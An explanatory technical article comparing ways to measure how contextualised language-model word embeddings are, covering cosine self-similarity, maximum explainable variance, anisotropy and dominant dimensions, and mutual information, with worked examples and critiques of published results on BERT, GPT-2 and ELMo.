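# Measuring how contextualised a word embedding is: cosine similarity, token identifiability and mutual information compared

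## Word vectors with and without context

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word in a language-processing system. Early systems such as word2vec and GloVe stored one vector, called a static embedding, for each word type (dictionary item) and reused it wherever the word appeared. Since about 2018, language models have computed a new vector, called a contextual embedding, for each occurrence of a word, based partly on the surrounding text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that a static embedding represents the meaning of a word type, while a contextual embedding represents the meaning of a single instance of that type. An embedding is more contextualised the further it departs from one fixed vector per word. Researchers have measured that departure mainly by cosine similarity, by trying to recover the word from its vector,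 and by mutual information.

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) uses the example sentences "Apple stock rises" and "Apple juice is healthy". A static embedding gives "Apple" the same vector in both, so that vector represents both the company and the fruit. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of mixture in the stored input vectors of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, where the nearest neighbours of "suit" include "lawsuit", "suited" and "slacks". But once BERT has processed the two Apple sentences, it has a different vector for "Apple" in each.

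### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common way to build the token list is byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, so frequent words become single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. BERT uses a related method, WordPiece, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It splits "infrequent" into "in", "fr", "e" and "quent", so the word has four vectors at every layer. Zhao and colleagues average the vectors of the pieces. Using only single-token words avoids the averaging but skews the sample towards frequent words.

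*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture used by BERT and nearly all later language models. A transformer looks up a vector for each token and passes the sequence through a stack of layers; the smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average for each position, combining transformed vectors from that position and others, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small network then transforms each position separately, so attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each step adds its output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, which is one reason to expect some trace of the original token to survive into the upper layers.

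Layer 0 is the input to this stack, before any information has passed between positions. It looks like a natural static baseline, and Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, uses it as one. In many models it is only nearly static. Attention by itself ignores word order: if someone shuffles the input tokens, the outputs come out shuffled in the same way and otherwise unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position vector to each token vector. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes the sum as

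h⁽⁰⁾ = e(x) + p,

where e(x) is the stored vector of token x and p the vector of its position. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, add a further vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two text segments. "Dog" as the third token and "dog" as the eighth thus have different layer-0 vectors in BERT, although neither contains anything about the neighbouring words. GPT-2, OpenAI's left-to-right model of 2019, adds position vectors too.

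Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. It adds nothing to the input, so layer 0 of such a model is exactly static. Li lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 among these models, and *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) notes that ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, also uses rotary encoding. Of the three models Ethayarajh compared (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2), only ELMo, a 2018 model, has an exactly static input layer, because it builds its input vectors from a word's characters without using position.

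Layer numbers may also differ between papers. Zhao and colleagues' "layer 0" for BERT already includes the effect of attention, and they treat the stored input vectors separately. Their layer 0 appears to correspond to what Ethayarajh would call layer 1.

### Two training objectives

A left-to-right language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. It must not attend to later positions, because they contain the tokens it is learning to predict. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. The model predicts each token from the top-layer vector of the preceding token. Training therefore shapes the top-layer vector at "Apple" to predict "stock" or "juice", and encourages it to keep information about "Apple" itself only as far as that helps predict later words.

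Under this restriction, GPT-2 computes the same vector for "Apple" in both Apple sentences at every layer, because the word comes first and nothing precedes it. A left-to-right model can give the word two different vectors only if the text before it differs, as in "They sold their Apple stock" and "They drank their Apple juice". *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses test sentences that place the same word after different text, so any difference between the word's two vectors must come from that text.

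BERT attends to the words on both sides of a token, so predicting the next word would be trivial because it is already in the input. Devlin and colleagues instead choose 15% of the tokens at random and train the model to restore them. They replace a chosen token with a special mask token 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and otherwise leave it unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "lunch was delicious" may lose its last word to a mask, become "lunch was gasp", or stay as it is. They don't mask every chosen token because the text BERT is used on after training contains no mask tokens.

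A masked language model predicts the missing token from the top-layer vector at that token's own position. Training therefore directly pushes this vector to identify the word at its position, which left-to-right training does not do. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data with each objective, hypothesising that the objective determines what a token's vector loses and gains from layer to layer. If they are right, a result about BERT's upper layers may not hold for GPT-2, even when the measure is sound.

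### Cosine similarity, entropy and mutual information

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a vector by ten does not change the value.

Suppose the stored vector for "dog" is (3, 4), and the position vectors are (0.5, 0) for the third position and (0, 0.5) for the eighth. The two layer-0 vectors are (3.5, 4) and (3, 4.5). Their dot product is 10.5 + 18 = 28.5 and their lengths are about 5.32 and 5.41, so their cosine is about 0.99. A static layer would give exactly 1. A word's self-similarity is the average of these cosines over all pairs of its occurrences.

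Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Papers usually write it with the letter H, but H is also the usual letter for a layer's vector, so Ent will stand for entropy. For a word W that takes the value w with probability p(w),

Ent(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w).

If W is "apple", "pear", "dog" or "cat" with equal probability, its entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the word. If "apple" has probability 1/2, "pear" 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. A vector cannot provide more information about W than W's entropy, so the choice of text sets an upper limit for any model.

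Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a word W and a vector H,

I(W; H) = Ent(W) − Ent(W | H),

where Ent(W | H) is the average uncertainty about the word that remains once the vector is known. Return to the four equally likely words, and imagine a layer whose vectors reveal only whether the word names a fruit or an animal. Two candidates always remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

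This figure is an average over representations, so it can hide large differences between them. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), a study of reading, also computes the reduction in uncertainty for each single representation and calls it the information gain. Suppose that in a different layer, half of the vectors identify the word exactly (a gain of 2 bits) and half give no information about it (a gain of 0). The mutual information is again 1 bit, but the best guesses are right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the fruit-or-animal layer. They are always right for the informative half of the vectors and right one time in four for the rest.

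### What "how contextualised?" can mean

Let W be the word type at some position, C its context, and H the vector that the model computes there at a given layer. The layer number goes in a subscript where it matters, as in H₀ or H₁₂. A trained model computes H from W and C by a fixed function, so

H = f(W, C),

and the same word in the same context always has the same vector. In a masked model C is the text on both sides; in a left-to-right model it is the preceding text only. The word's position counts as part of C, which is why H₀ in BERT still depends slightly on context. In practice W is usually a token from the model's vocabulary, and researchers normally run a masked model on unaltered text, so that W is the token in the input and not a mask.

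With these letters in place, the question of how contextualised a layer is splits into three.

| Question | Measure | Result for a static layer with a distinct vector per word |
|---|---|---|
| With W fixed, how much does H vary as C changes? | Cosine similarity between occurrences | 1 |
| Given H, is it possible to name W? | Token identifiability rate, the share of tokens correctly recovered | 100% |
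| How many bits about W remain in H? | Mutual information I(W; H) | All of Ent(W) |

All three measures agree on a static layer like this one, but they can disagree on other layers. Suppose a layer gives "Apple" the vector (1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 1) in another. The cosine between them is 0, which suggests complete dependence on context. But if no other word ever has either of those vectors, a lookup table can still identify "Apple" every time. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found something similar in BERT, where tokens mix heavily with their context yet remain largely identifiable. They see no necessary conflict, because a vector can take in context and keep the essentials of the original word.

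None of the three questions asks directly whether a vector has gained useful context. The two layer-0 vectors for "dog" differ, but only because of where the word stood, which is no help in working out what kind of dog the sentence is about. A drop in I(W; H) is no better as evidence, since a layer can lose information about the word without gaining any about its surroundings. A rule for splitting mutual information makes the missing part visible:

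I(W, C; H) = I(W; H) + I(C; H | W).

The last term measures, in bits, the information that H contains about the context beyond what the word alone would provide. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies this split with the preceding tokens as the context. Across 47 models, those with less information about the current token and more about the nearby context tended to perform better. This is some evidence that information about local context helps performance, though a correlation across models cannot show which parts of that information helped.

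Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness directly, defining contextualisation as how well a model interprets a word in context. They trained classifiers to predict 34 semantic classes, such as "food" and "organization", from BERT's vectors. The classifiers reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of almost 85%. Most of the improvement came in the lower layers, and the top two added little. BERT's best layer also beat a simple contextual vector, made by averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in the sentence, by 0.16 in F1, so attention was contributing more than a blend of the neighbouring words.

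Of these tests, theirs comes closest to what most people would mean by understanding a word in context, but it depends on a labelled list of meanings, and a vector that gained only grammatical information might score no better on it. Ethayarajh says in a summary of the 2019 study for the Stanford AI Lab blog that there is no definitive measure of contextuality. Cosine similarity, token recovery and mutual information at least don't require anyone to decide in advance which distinctions of meaning matter.

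## Comparing a word's occurrences by cosine similarity

If a layer gives a word the same vector in every context, the word's self-similarity is 1. Ethayarajh measured how far self-similarity falls below 1 at each layer of three language models. He also measured how similar the words within a sentence become, and how much of a word's variation a single vector could account for.

### Self-similarity and its baseline

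Let h₁, …, hₙ be the vectors that one layer computes for n occurrences of the word w, each in a different sentence. The self-similarity of w at that layer is

SelfSim(w) = Σ cos(hⱼ, hₖ) / (n² − n),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with j ≠ k.

Suppose a layer gives "dog" the vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) in three sentences. Each has length 5, so each cosine is a dot product divided by 25. That makes 24/25 = 0.96 for the first and second vectors, 15/25 = 0.6 for the first and third, and 20/25 = 0.8 for the second and third. The average is about 0.79. (The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 6 instead of 3, which comes to the same thing.)

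Whether 0.79 is high depends on the layer. Most layers of these models show anisotropy, a tendency of all vectors to point in similar directions. If two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.1, the three dogs are very alike. If random words average 0.8, the dogs are slightly less alike than words that have nothing to do with each other. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline:

Baseline = average of cos(hₓ, hᵧ) over randomly chosen occurrences x and y of any words,

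SelfSim\*(w) = SelfSim(w) − Baseline.

The adjusted score for "dog" is 0.69 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. Each layer of each version of a model needs its own baseline. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used extra training to let Llama models attend in both directions, and found that this step alone raised the average similarity between random words in every layer.

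The whole procedure takes five steps:

1. Collect sentences in which the same words recur, and record where each word appears.
2. Drop words with too few different contexts. Ethayarajh's minimum was five.
3. Run the sentences through the model and store every word's vector at every layer, including layer 0.
4. At each layer, compute self-similarity for a random sample of words, and the baseline from a random sample of occurrences. Ethayarajh used 1,000 sampled word representations for each estimate.
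5. Subtract the layer's baseline from the raw scores and average over words.

### Self-similarity at different depths

Ethayarajh applied this to ELMo, which has two hidden layers, and to 12-layer versions of BERT (base, cased) and GPT-2. This BERT version was the closest to GPT-2 in depth and vector size. The sentences came from the SemEval semantic textual similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, which are suitable because the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back".

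In all three models, adjusted self-similarity fell with depth, and the Stanford AI Lab summary calls the decrease almost monotonic. ELMo's score started at exactly 1 because its input layer is static. GPT-2 had the lowest scores, and Ethayarajh describes its last layer as almost maximally context-specific. But the average cosine similarity between random words in that layer is nearly 1, so subtracting this baseline would alone bring any word's score down to about 0.

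Ethayarajh explains the trend by analogy with image classifiers, whose lower layers respond to generic features such as edges and whose upper layers respond to features of particular classes. Similarly, a language model's upper layers would become more specific to the context to predict the next word better. This explanation fits GPT-2 well enough but BERT less well, because BERT is trained to restore the word at the same position, which favours top-layer vectors that stay close to that word.

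These models date from 2018 and 2019, but papers still treat the result as established. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), for instance, cites falling self-similarity as background. Studies that measured something similar in other models support the general trend, though with complications.

In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement on a model that reads text as images. The model cuts a rendered sentence into patches of two characters each and learns to reconstruct hidden patches. Its upper layers also had lower self-similarity. A second experiment used pairs of sentences containing the same target word, used in either a similar or a different way. In BERT, the gap in similarity between words in similar contexts and random words narrowed steadily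 from layer to layer, as the 2019 result would suggest. In the pixel model, the gap widened until the final layers. Lotz and colleagues point out that random words start out more alike in the pixel model because all its inputs pass through one shared patch embedding. So in this model, the cosines between a word's occurrences can fall with depth while those occurrences become easier to tell from random words, a trend that raw self-similarity alone does not show.

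Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, provide related evidence from a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right model with 36 layers. They ran 10,000 occurrences of nouns from Wikipedia through it, each preceded by at least three full sentences, and varied the number of different nouns in the sample. They then measured what share of each occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same noun. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of them were, however varied the sample. The share dropped in the later layers, to around 0.2–0.4 by the end for the most varied samples. That is still far above chance, which would be about 1 in 5,000 for a sample of 5,000 different nouns.

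The late drop agrees with Ethayarajh's trend, although this curve stays flat for much of the network before falling. The two curves are compatible because a word's occurrences can be far apart, which lowers self-similarity, and still be closer to each other than to any other word.

### Stopwords and frequent words

Ethayarajh was surprised to find that stopwords (common grammatical words) had some of the lowest self-similarities of all words, across all layers. In ELMo, the words with the lowest average self-similarity were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to".

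To use the Stanford AI Lab summary's example, a model might keep one vector for "mouse" the rodent and another for the computer device, or it might produce a different vector in every context. If it kept one vector per sense, the vectors of words with few senses should vary little. But "the" varies more than most nouns, even though it has no comparable ambiguity. Ethayarajh concludes that the variation comes from the variety of contexts a word appears in, not from its ambiguity.

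The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second, because stopwords are also the most frequent words in the language. Lotz and colleagues compared the 100 most frequent words in their model's training text with 100 words that occur about 1,000 times each, using 100 sentences per word. The frequent words again had lower self-similarity. They attribute this to frequent words receiving more updates in training, which moves their vectors further from their random starting points and lets the model learn to contextualise them better. But frequent words also appear in more varied contexts, and neither study separates the effect of frequency from the effect of varied contexts. A test would need words of equal frequency, some used in varied contexts and others mostly in set phrases.

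### Words in the same sentence

Low self-similarity can arise in two quite different ways. A layer might pull all the words of a sentence towards each other, so that "dog" takes on the flavour of whatever surrounds it. Or it might move each word in a direction of its own. To distinguish these, Ethayarajh compares each word in a sentence with the sentence's average vector. For a sentence s of n words with vectors h₁, …, hₙ and mean h̄,

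IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σ cos(h̄, hᵢ).

The adjustment subtracts the same baseline as before, the average cosine of two random words. Across 500 random sentences, words in the same sentence grew more alike in ELMo's upper layers as self-similarity fell. In BERT they mostly grew less alike, though their similarity stayed above the baseline. In GPT-2 the adjusted score was close to 0 in most layers and highest in the input layer, where no contextualisation has happened yet. Ethayarajh reads BERT's pattern as a more nuanced kind of contextualisation, in which a shared sentence affects how two words are represented without making them similar in meaning.

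There is a problem with the baseline, however. The sentence mean contains the word that is being compared with it, so some similarity is automatic. Take ten vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other. Their pairwise cosines are 0, so the baseline is 0. But each has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their mean. More generally, if every pair among n equally long vectors has cosine b, then

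IntraSim = √(b + (1 − b)/n).

With ten words and b = 0.6, that is 0.80, which leaves 0.20 after the subtraction.

So ten words drawn at random from different texts would also score above the baseline, and the excess would shrink as a layer became more anisotropic. The adjusted scores for ELMo and BERT are above 0.20 in all but one layer, but this effect alone could produce scores of about that size. The scores therefore do not show that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words, and part of BERT's decline could come from rising anisotropy alone. A fairer baseline would apply IntraSim to artificial sentences of the same length, made from random word occurrences.

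Lotz and colleagues used a variant that compares a single word with the mean of its sentence. They found that rare words were closer to the sentence mean than frequent ones, and concluded that frequent words keep more of their own meaning in context. This mean, too, includes the word itself. Rare words tend to be longer, so they take up more patches and weigh more heavily in the mean, which may explain some of the difference.

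### Does one vector explain less than 5% of the variance?

The third measure has produced the most quotable result. Stack a word's n vectors as the rows of a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be the matrix's singular values in descending order. The square of σ₁ is the largest total that the squared projections of the rows onto any single direction can reach, and that direction is the first principal component. The maximum explainable variance is

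MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ².

Ethayarajh introduces maximum explainable variance as an upper bound on how well a static embedding could replace a word's contextual embeddings. A value of 1 would mean that a static vector could replace them perfectly. The baseline is the same measure for a random assortment of words. With this baseline subtracted, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models, and Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement even in the best case.

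For GPT-2, the figure is below 5% mostly because of the subtraction. Its raw MEV averaged around 30% in layers 2 to 11, meaning that one direction explains about 30% of the variance in a word's vectors. The figure below 5% is how much this exceeds the share that one direction explains for random words. The Stanford AI Lab summary explains the adjustment in a separate section, but mentions it only in a footnote when listing the 5% figure among its main findings.

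For ELMo and BERT, Ethayarajh reports that even the raw average was below 5% in all layers. The formula as printed can give values this low only if self-similarity is also below 5%. To see why, let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors scaled to length 1, with mean m and self-similarity S.

- The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared lengths, which is n.
- σ₁² is at least the total squared projection onto the direction of m. The projections onto that direction average |m|, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this total is at least n|m|².
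- Dividing by n gives MEV ≥ |m|². Writing |m|² out as the average of all n² cosines, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself, gives

MEV ≥ |m|² = S + (1 − S)/n ≥ S.

For the three dog vectors, S is 0.79, the bound is 0.858 and MEV is 0.861. If the vectors differ in length, S becomes a weighted average of the cosines in which longer vectors count for more, but the argument is otherwise the same.

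The published results fall below this bound. ELMo's input layer has a self-similarity of exactly 1, so its MEV must be 100%, yet the text gives raw MEV as below 5% "for all layers of ELMo". In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than random words are. Unless vector lengths are very uneven, the printed formula should give values above 60% there, but the reported average is about 30%.

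The most likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted each word's own mean vector at some point. Standard principal component analysis does this, as the Data 100 course notes show. In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) follow Ethayarajh's definitions closely but state that they centre the matrix before computing MEV. In the last layer of BERT-large, "marriage" had an MEV of 0.06 and an adjusted self-similarity of 0.31. Without centring, its MEV would have to be at least 0.31.

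Centring changes what MEV measures. Suppose a word has 101 occurrences, and each vector has a 3 in the same shared coordinate and a 1 in a coordinate that no other occurrence uses. The cosine between any two vectors is 9/10, and a static vector that keeps only the shared part retains 90% of their squared length. Uncentred MEV is just over 90%. Subtracting the mean removes the shared coordinate and leaves the variance spread evenly over 100 directions, so MEV drops to 1%. Centred MEV therefore gives almost the lowest possible score to a word that is nearly static by any ordinary standard.

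The mean of a word's occurrences is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them, so in that sense it is their best single substitute. Centred MEV subtracts the mean first. It therefore measures how closely the departures from the mean line up in one direction, and sets no upper limit on how well a static vector can stand in for the occurrences. Like Ethayarajh, Haket and Daniels conclude from their low values that a static embedding would be a poor substitute, and the same objection applies.

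Leaving out the mean discards a substantial part of a representation. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, divide a representation into a corpus average and a part that the context supplies. Using only each token type's input vector and the model's frozen weights and average attention between pairs of token types, they could reproduce how the type's average vector changes through the layers, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. They also centre their data, but to remove directions that words share.

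None of this shows that static vectors are good replacements, because high uncentred MEV may come largely from directions that all words in a layer share, and a vector made of those directions would not identify the word. If the 5% figure came from centred vectors, it does support Ethayarajh's other conclusion, that the models do not simply assign each word one of a few fixed sense vectors. With k fixed vectors, the departures from the mean span at most k − 1 directions, so the first principal component must explain at least 1/(k − 1) of the variance. A value below 5% would need more than 21 different vectors.

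A word's occurrences can still form looser groups when its MEV is low. Haket and Daniels found an MEV of 0.06 for "duty" in transcripts of British conversations, yet a clustering method separated its occurrences into five groups. On inspection, these corresponded to being on or off duty, taxes on goods, obligations, and the phrases "call of duty" and "heavy duty".

### Static vectors from the first principal component

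Ethayarajh also used the first principal component as a new static vector for each word, and tested these vectors on nine benchmarks of word similarity, analogies and categorisation. The table compares their scores on four of the benchmarks with those of GloVe and FastText, two conventional sets of static embeddings.

| Static vectors | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MEN (similarity) | Google (analogies) | BLESS (categories) |
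|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| FastText | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.375 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.200 | 0.236 | 0.365 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.082 | 0.184 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.220 |

Vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on seven of the nine benchmarks and FastText on six. BERT's upper layers did worse than its lower ones, and GPT-2 did much worse than the other two models. Ethayarajh attributes both differences to context-specificity, because one component represents a word's vectors less well the more they vary. In GPT-2, anisotropy may matter as much. When random words have a cosine of 0.6, the first component of an uncentred matrix points largely in a direction common to all words, so it does little to distinguish them.

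The good scores for BERT also suggest that the study did not subtract each word's mean before the decomposition when it computed its variances. If it had, the first component for "dog" would be the direction in which the word's occurrences differ most from one another, and there is no obvious reason why that direction should be closer to the first component for "wolf" than to the one for "teapot". A component close to the word's mean could easily reflect that similarity.

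A mixed calculation could reconcile the two results. It finds the first component without centring, then measures the variance along that component around the mean. In the example with 101 occurrences, this gives exactly 0%, because every vector has the same projection onto the component. A mixed calculation would also avoid the lower bound on centred MEV, which is at least 25% for a word with only five occurrences. With centred MEV, an average below 5% would require most of the sampled words to be much more frequent than the minimum of five contexts.

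This is an inference from the published numbers, and the documentation of the released code neither confirms it nor rules it out. The documentation describes the unadjusted values of explained variance as high and attributes this to the missing baseline subtraction. That is hard to reconcile with raw averages below 5% for ELMo and BERT, although the remark may concern GPT-2. The repository's analysis script, analyze.py, computes the statistic, so anyone trying to reproduce the 5% figure can check there where it subtracts the mean. For a new study, it is simpler to report either the uncentred ratio or the average squared distance from the word's mean, and to state which.

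*Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) takes the idea of extracting static vectors further. It starts from a sentence encoder, a contextual model trained to produce one vector per sentence, and extracts a fixed vector for each word. It then refines these vectors with sentence-level principal component analysis, followed by further training. Each sentence is represented by the average of its words' fixed vectors. On the English part of a large benchmark of embedding tasks, these averages did better than SimCSE, a contextual sentence encoder from 2021.

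## Correcting cosine similarity for shared directions and dominant dimensions

Subtracting a baseline from self-similarity puts a ceiling on the result. Raw self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so

SelfSim\*(w) ≤ 1 − Baseline.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured an average cosine of 0.885 between random tokens in GPT-2's last layer. Subtracting this baseline leaves a maximum adjusted self-similarity of 0.115, even for a word whose vector is identical in every sentence. In BERT's last layer they measured a baseline of 0.370, so the maximum is 0.630. The low maximum explains why Ethayarajh's adjusted score for GPT-2's last layer was close to 0. It may also explain part of the decline in adjusted scores with depth, since the baseline generally rises towards the upper layers.

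### Normalised self-similarity

A simple repair is to divide by the ceiling. If S is the average self-similarity at a layer and B the baseline,

Normalised self-similarity = (S − B) / (1 − B).

An adjusted score of 0.05 is then 43% of the maximum in GPT-2's last layer, but only 8% in BERT's.

The ratio also has a direct meaning. Scale every vector in the layer to length 1, so that only directions differ, and let M be the mean of the scaled vectors. Their average squared distance from M is 1 − |M|², and |M|² equals the average cosine of two occurrences drawn independently, which is B. So the total variance in direction is 1 − B. By the same reasoning, the occurrences of one word vary around their own mean by 1 − SelfSim(w), which averages 1 − S over all words. The difference,

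(1 − B) − (1 − S) = S − B,

is the variance of the word means around M. Normalised self-similarity is therefore the share of directional variance that lies between word types. It is 1 if every word has a single direction of its own, and 0 if all words have the same mean direction.

This only works if both averages weight the words in the same way. If B comes from running text, where words like "the" appear often, while S counts each word type once, the ratio can no longer be read as a share. To make the baseline match S, one can draw a word type first and then one of its occurrences.

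If a layer of vectors of length 1 has B = 0 and S = 0.5, appending the same number c to every vector changes a cosine of x to (x + c²)/(1 + c²). With c² = 7.7, B rises to 0.885 and S to about 0.943. The new coordinate is the same for every token, so it carries no information about word or context, yet the adjusted score drops from 0.5 to 0.06. The division keeps the normalised score at 0.5.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling error. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 transformer, the baseline is 0.981, so an error of 0.005 in S shifts the normalised score by 26 percentage points. The division does not help when the shared coordinate varies from token to token, which is common in these models.

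### Which coordinates produce the similarity

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|).

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the baseline by averaging its term in the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They did this for every layer of GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). All four models use vectors with 768 coordinates, so each coordinate would contribute 0.13% of the baseline if all contributed equally.

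| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In layer 11, one coordinate accounts for 88% of the expected similarity in BERT and over 99% in XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions; the term here is dominant dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, the largest has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the static embeddings word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate accounts for more than 10.5%. So in these contextual models, the "narrow cone" that researchers often describe, in which all vectors point roughly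 the same way, lies along one or a few axes.

How a large coordinate distorts cosine similarity depends on whether it varies across tokens. The vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 0.99 although they share only the third coordinate. If that coordinate is 10 for every token, all cosines rise, but the ranking of pairs can stay the same. If it varies widely, cosine similarity measures little besides that coordinate. For example, (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, −10) have a cosine of −0.98 although their other coordinates are identical.

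To separate the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most to the cosines, then correlated the new cosines with the old ones over the same token pairs. The squared correlation, r², is the share of variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain. Removing one coordinate from BERT's layer 11 gave an r² of 0.046, so that coordinate almost entirely determined which pairs counted as similar. In GPT-2's last layer, removing the largest contributor gave an r² of 0.819, so that coordinate mostly shifted all the cosines by a similar amount. Removing the three largest lowered r² to 0.232. In the input layers of both models, the remaining coordinates explained over 99% of the variance.

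Some of the published r² values need checking. For all four transformers, the values for three and for five removed coordinates agree to three decimals in every layer, and those for RoBERTa and XLNet are the same for cosine similarity as for Euclidean distance, so some of these columns are probably copies. The BERT result for one removed coordinate isn't duplicated in either way. With Euclidean distance, r² in the same layer is 0.434, so switching to distance helps only partly.

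They also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the same dimensions as cosine similarity does. In each of the last four layers, they set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where zeroing a dominant dimension often had more effect than zeroing an ordinary one, but much less than its weight in the cosine would suggest.

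### First positions and full stops

Many of the dominant dimensions take distinctive values for full stops or for the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Different words get almost the same vector because they come first. The figures for RoBERTa are similar, but its inputs normally begin with a special start marker, unlike GPT-2's, so the comparison there may be mostly between copies of the same marker.

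Later work on larger models explains how this happens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few extremely large values at fixed coordinates in the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while a typical value is 0.2. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token.

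*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how huge values arise in the vectors of Llama and Qwen models. The first token of a left-to-right model can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. The resulting vector points in a direction that an early feed-forward block (the small network after attention) amplifies enormously. The huge values persist until blocks near the end of the network cancel them. In all seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced these values when placed first, and in Llama 2 7B the vectors of the affected tokens had cosines close to 1.

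First-position occurrences of a word resemble each other and differ from all later ones, which distorts self-similarity. If a word has ten occurrences, two of them at the start of a text, 16 of the 45 pairs compare a first-position vector with a later one. The low cosines of these pairs count as contextualisation, although they reflect only the word's position. The easy remedy is to leave out first-position tokens or to put every target word well inside its text.

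Full stops are harder to handle because, in Llama 2 7B, only the first one in a text spikes, which makes its vector unlike those of later full stops. In Mixtral-8x7B, "and" and "of" can spike too, mostly early in the text. These spikes could contribute to the low self-similarity of stopwords in such models, but they cannot explain the same pattern in ELMo, which is not a transformer.

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) trace the dominant dimensions of BERT and RoBERTa to the position vectors at the input. They trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the dominant dimensions appeared only in the model that had them. But the model without position vectors was also much worse at predicting words, which could also explain why it had no dominant dimensions. Its perplexity (roughly the number of equally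 likely words it had to choose between) was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other model. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) set the relevant input values of BERT to zero and concluded that the input layer was not responsible. They point instead to the learned scaling factors in BERT's normalisation steps.

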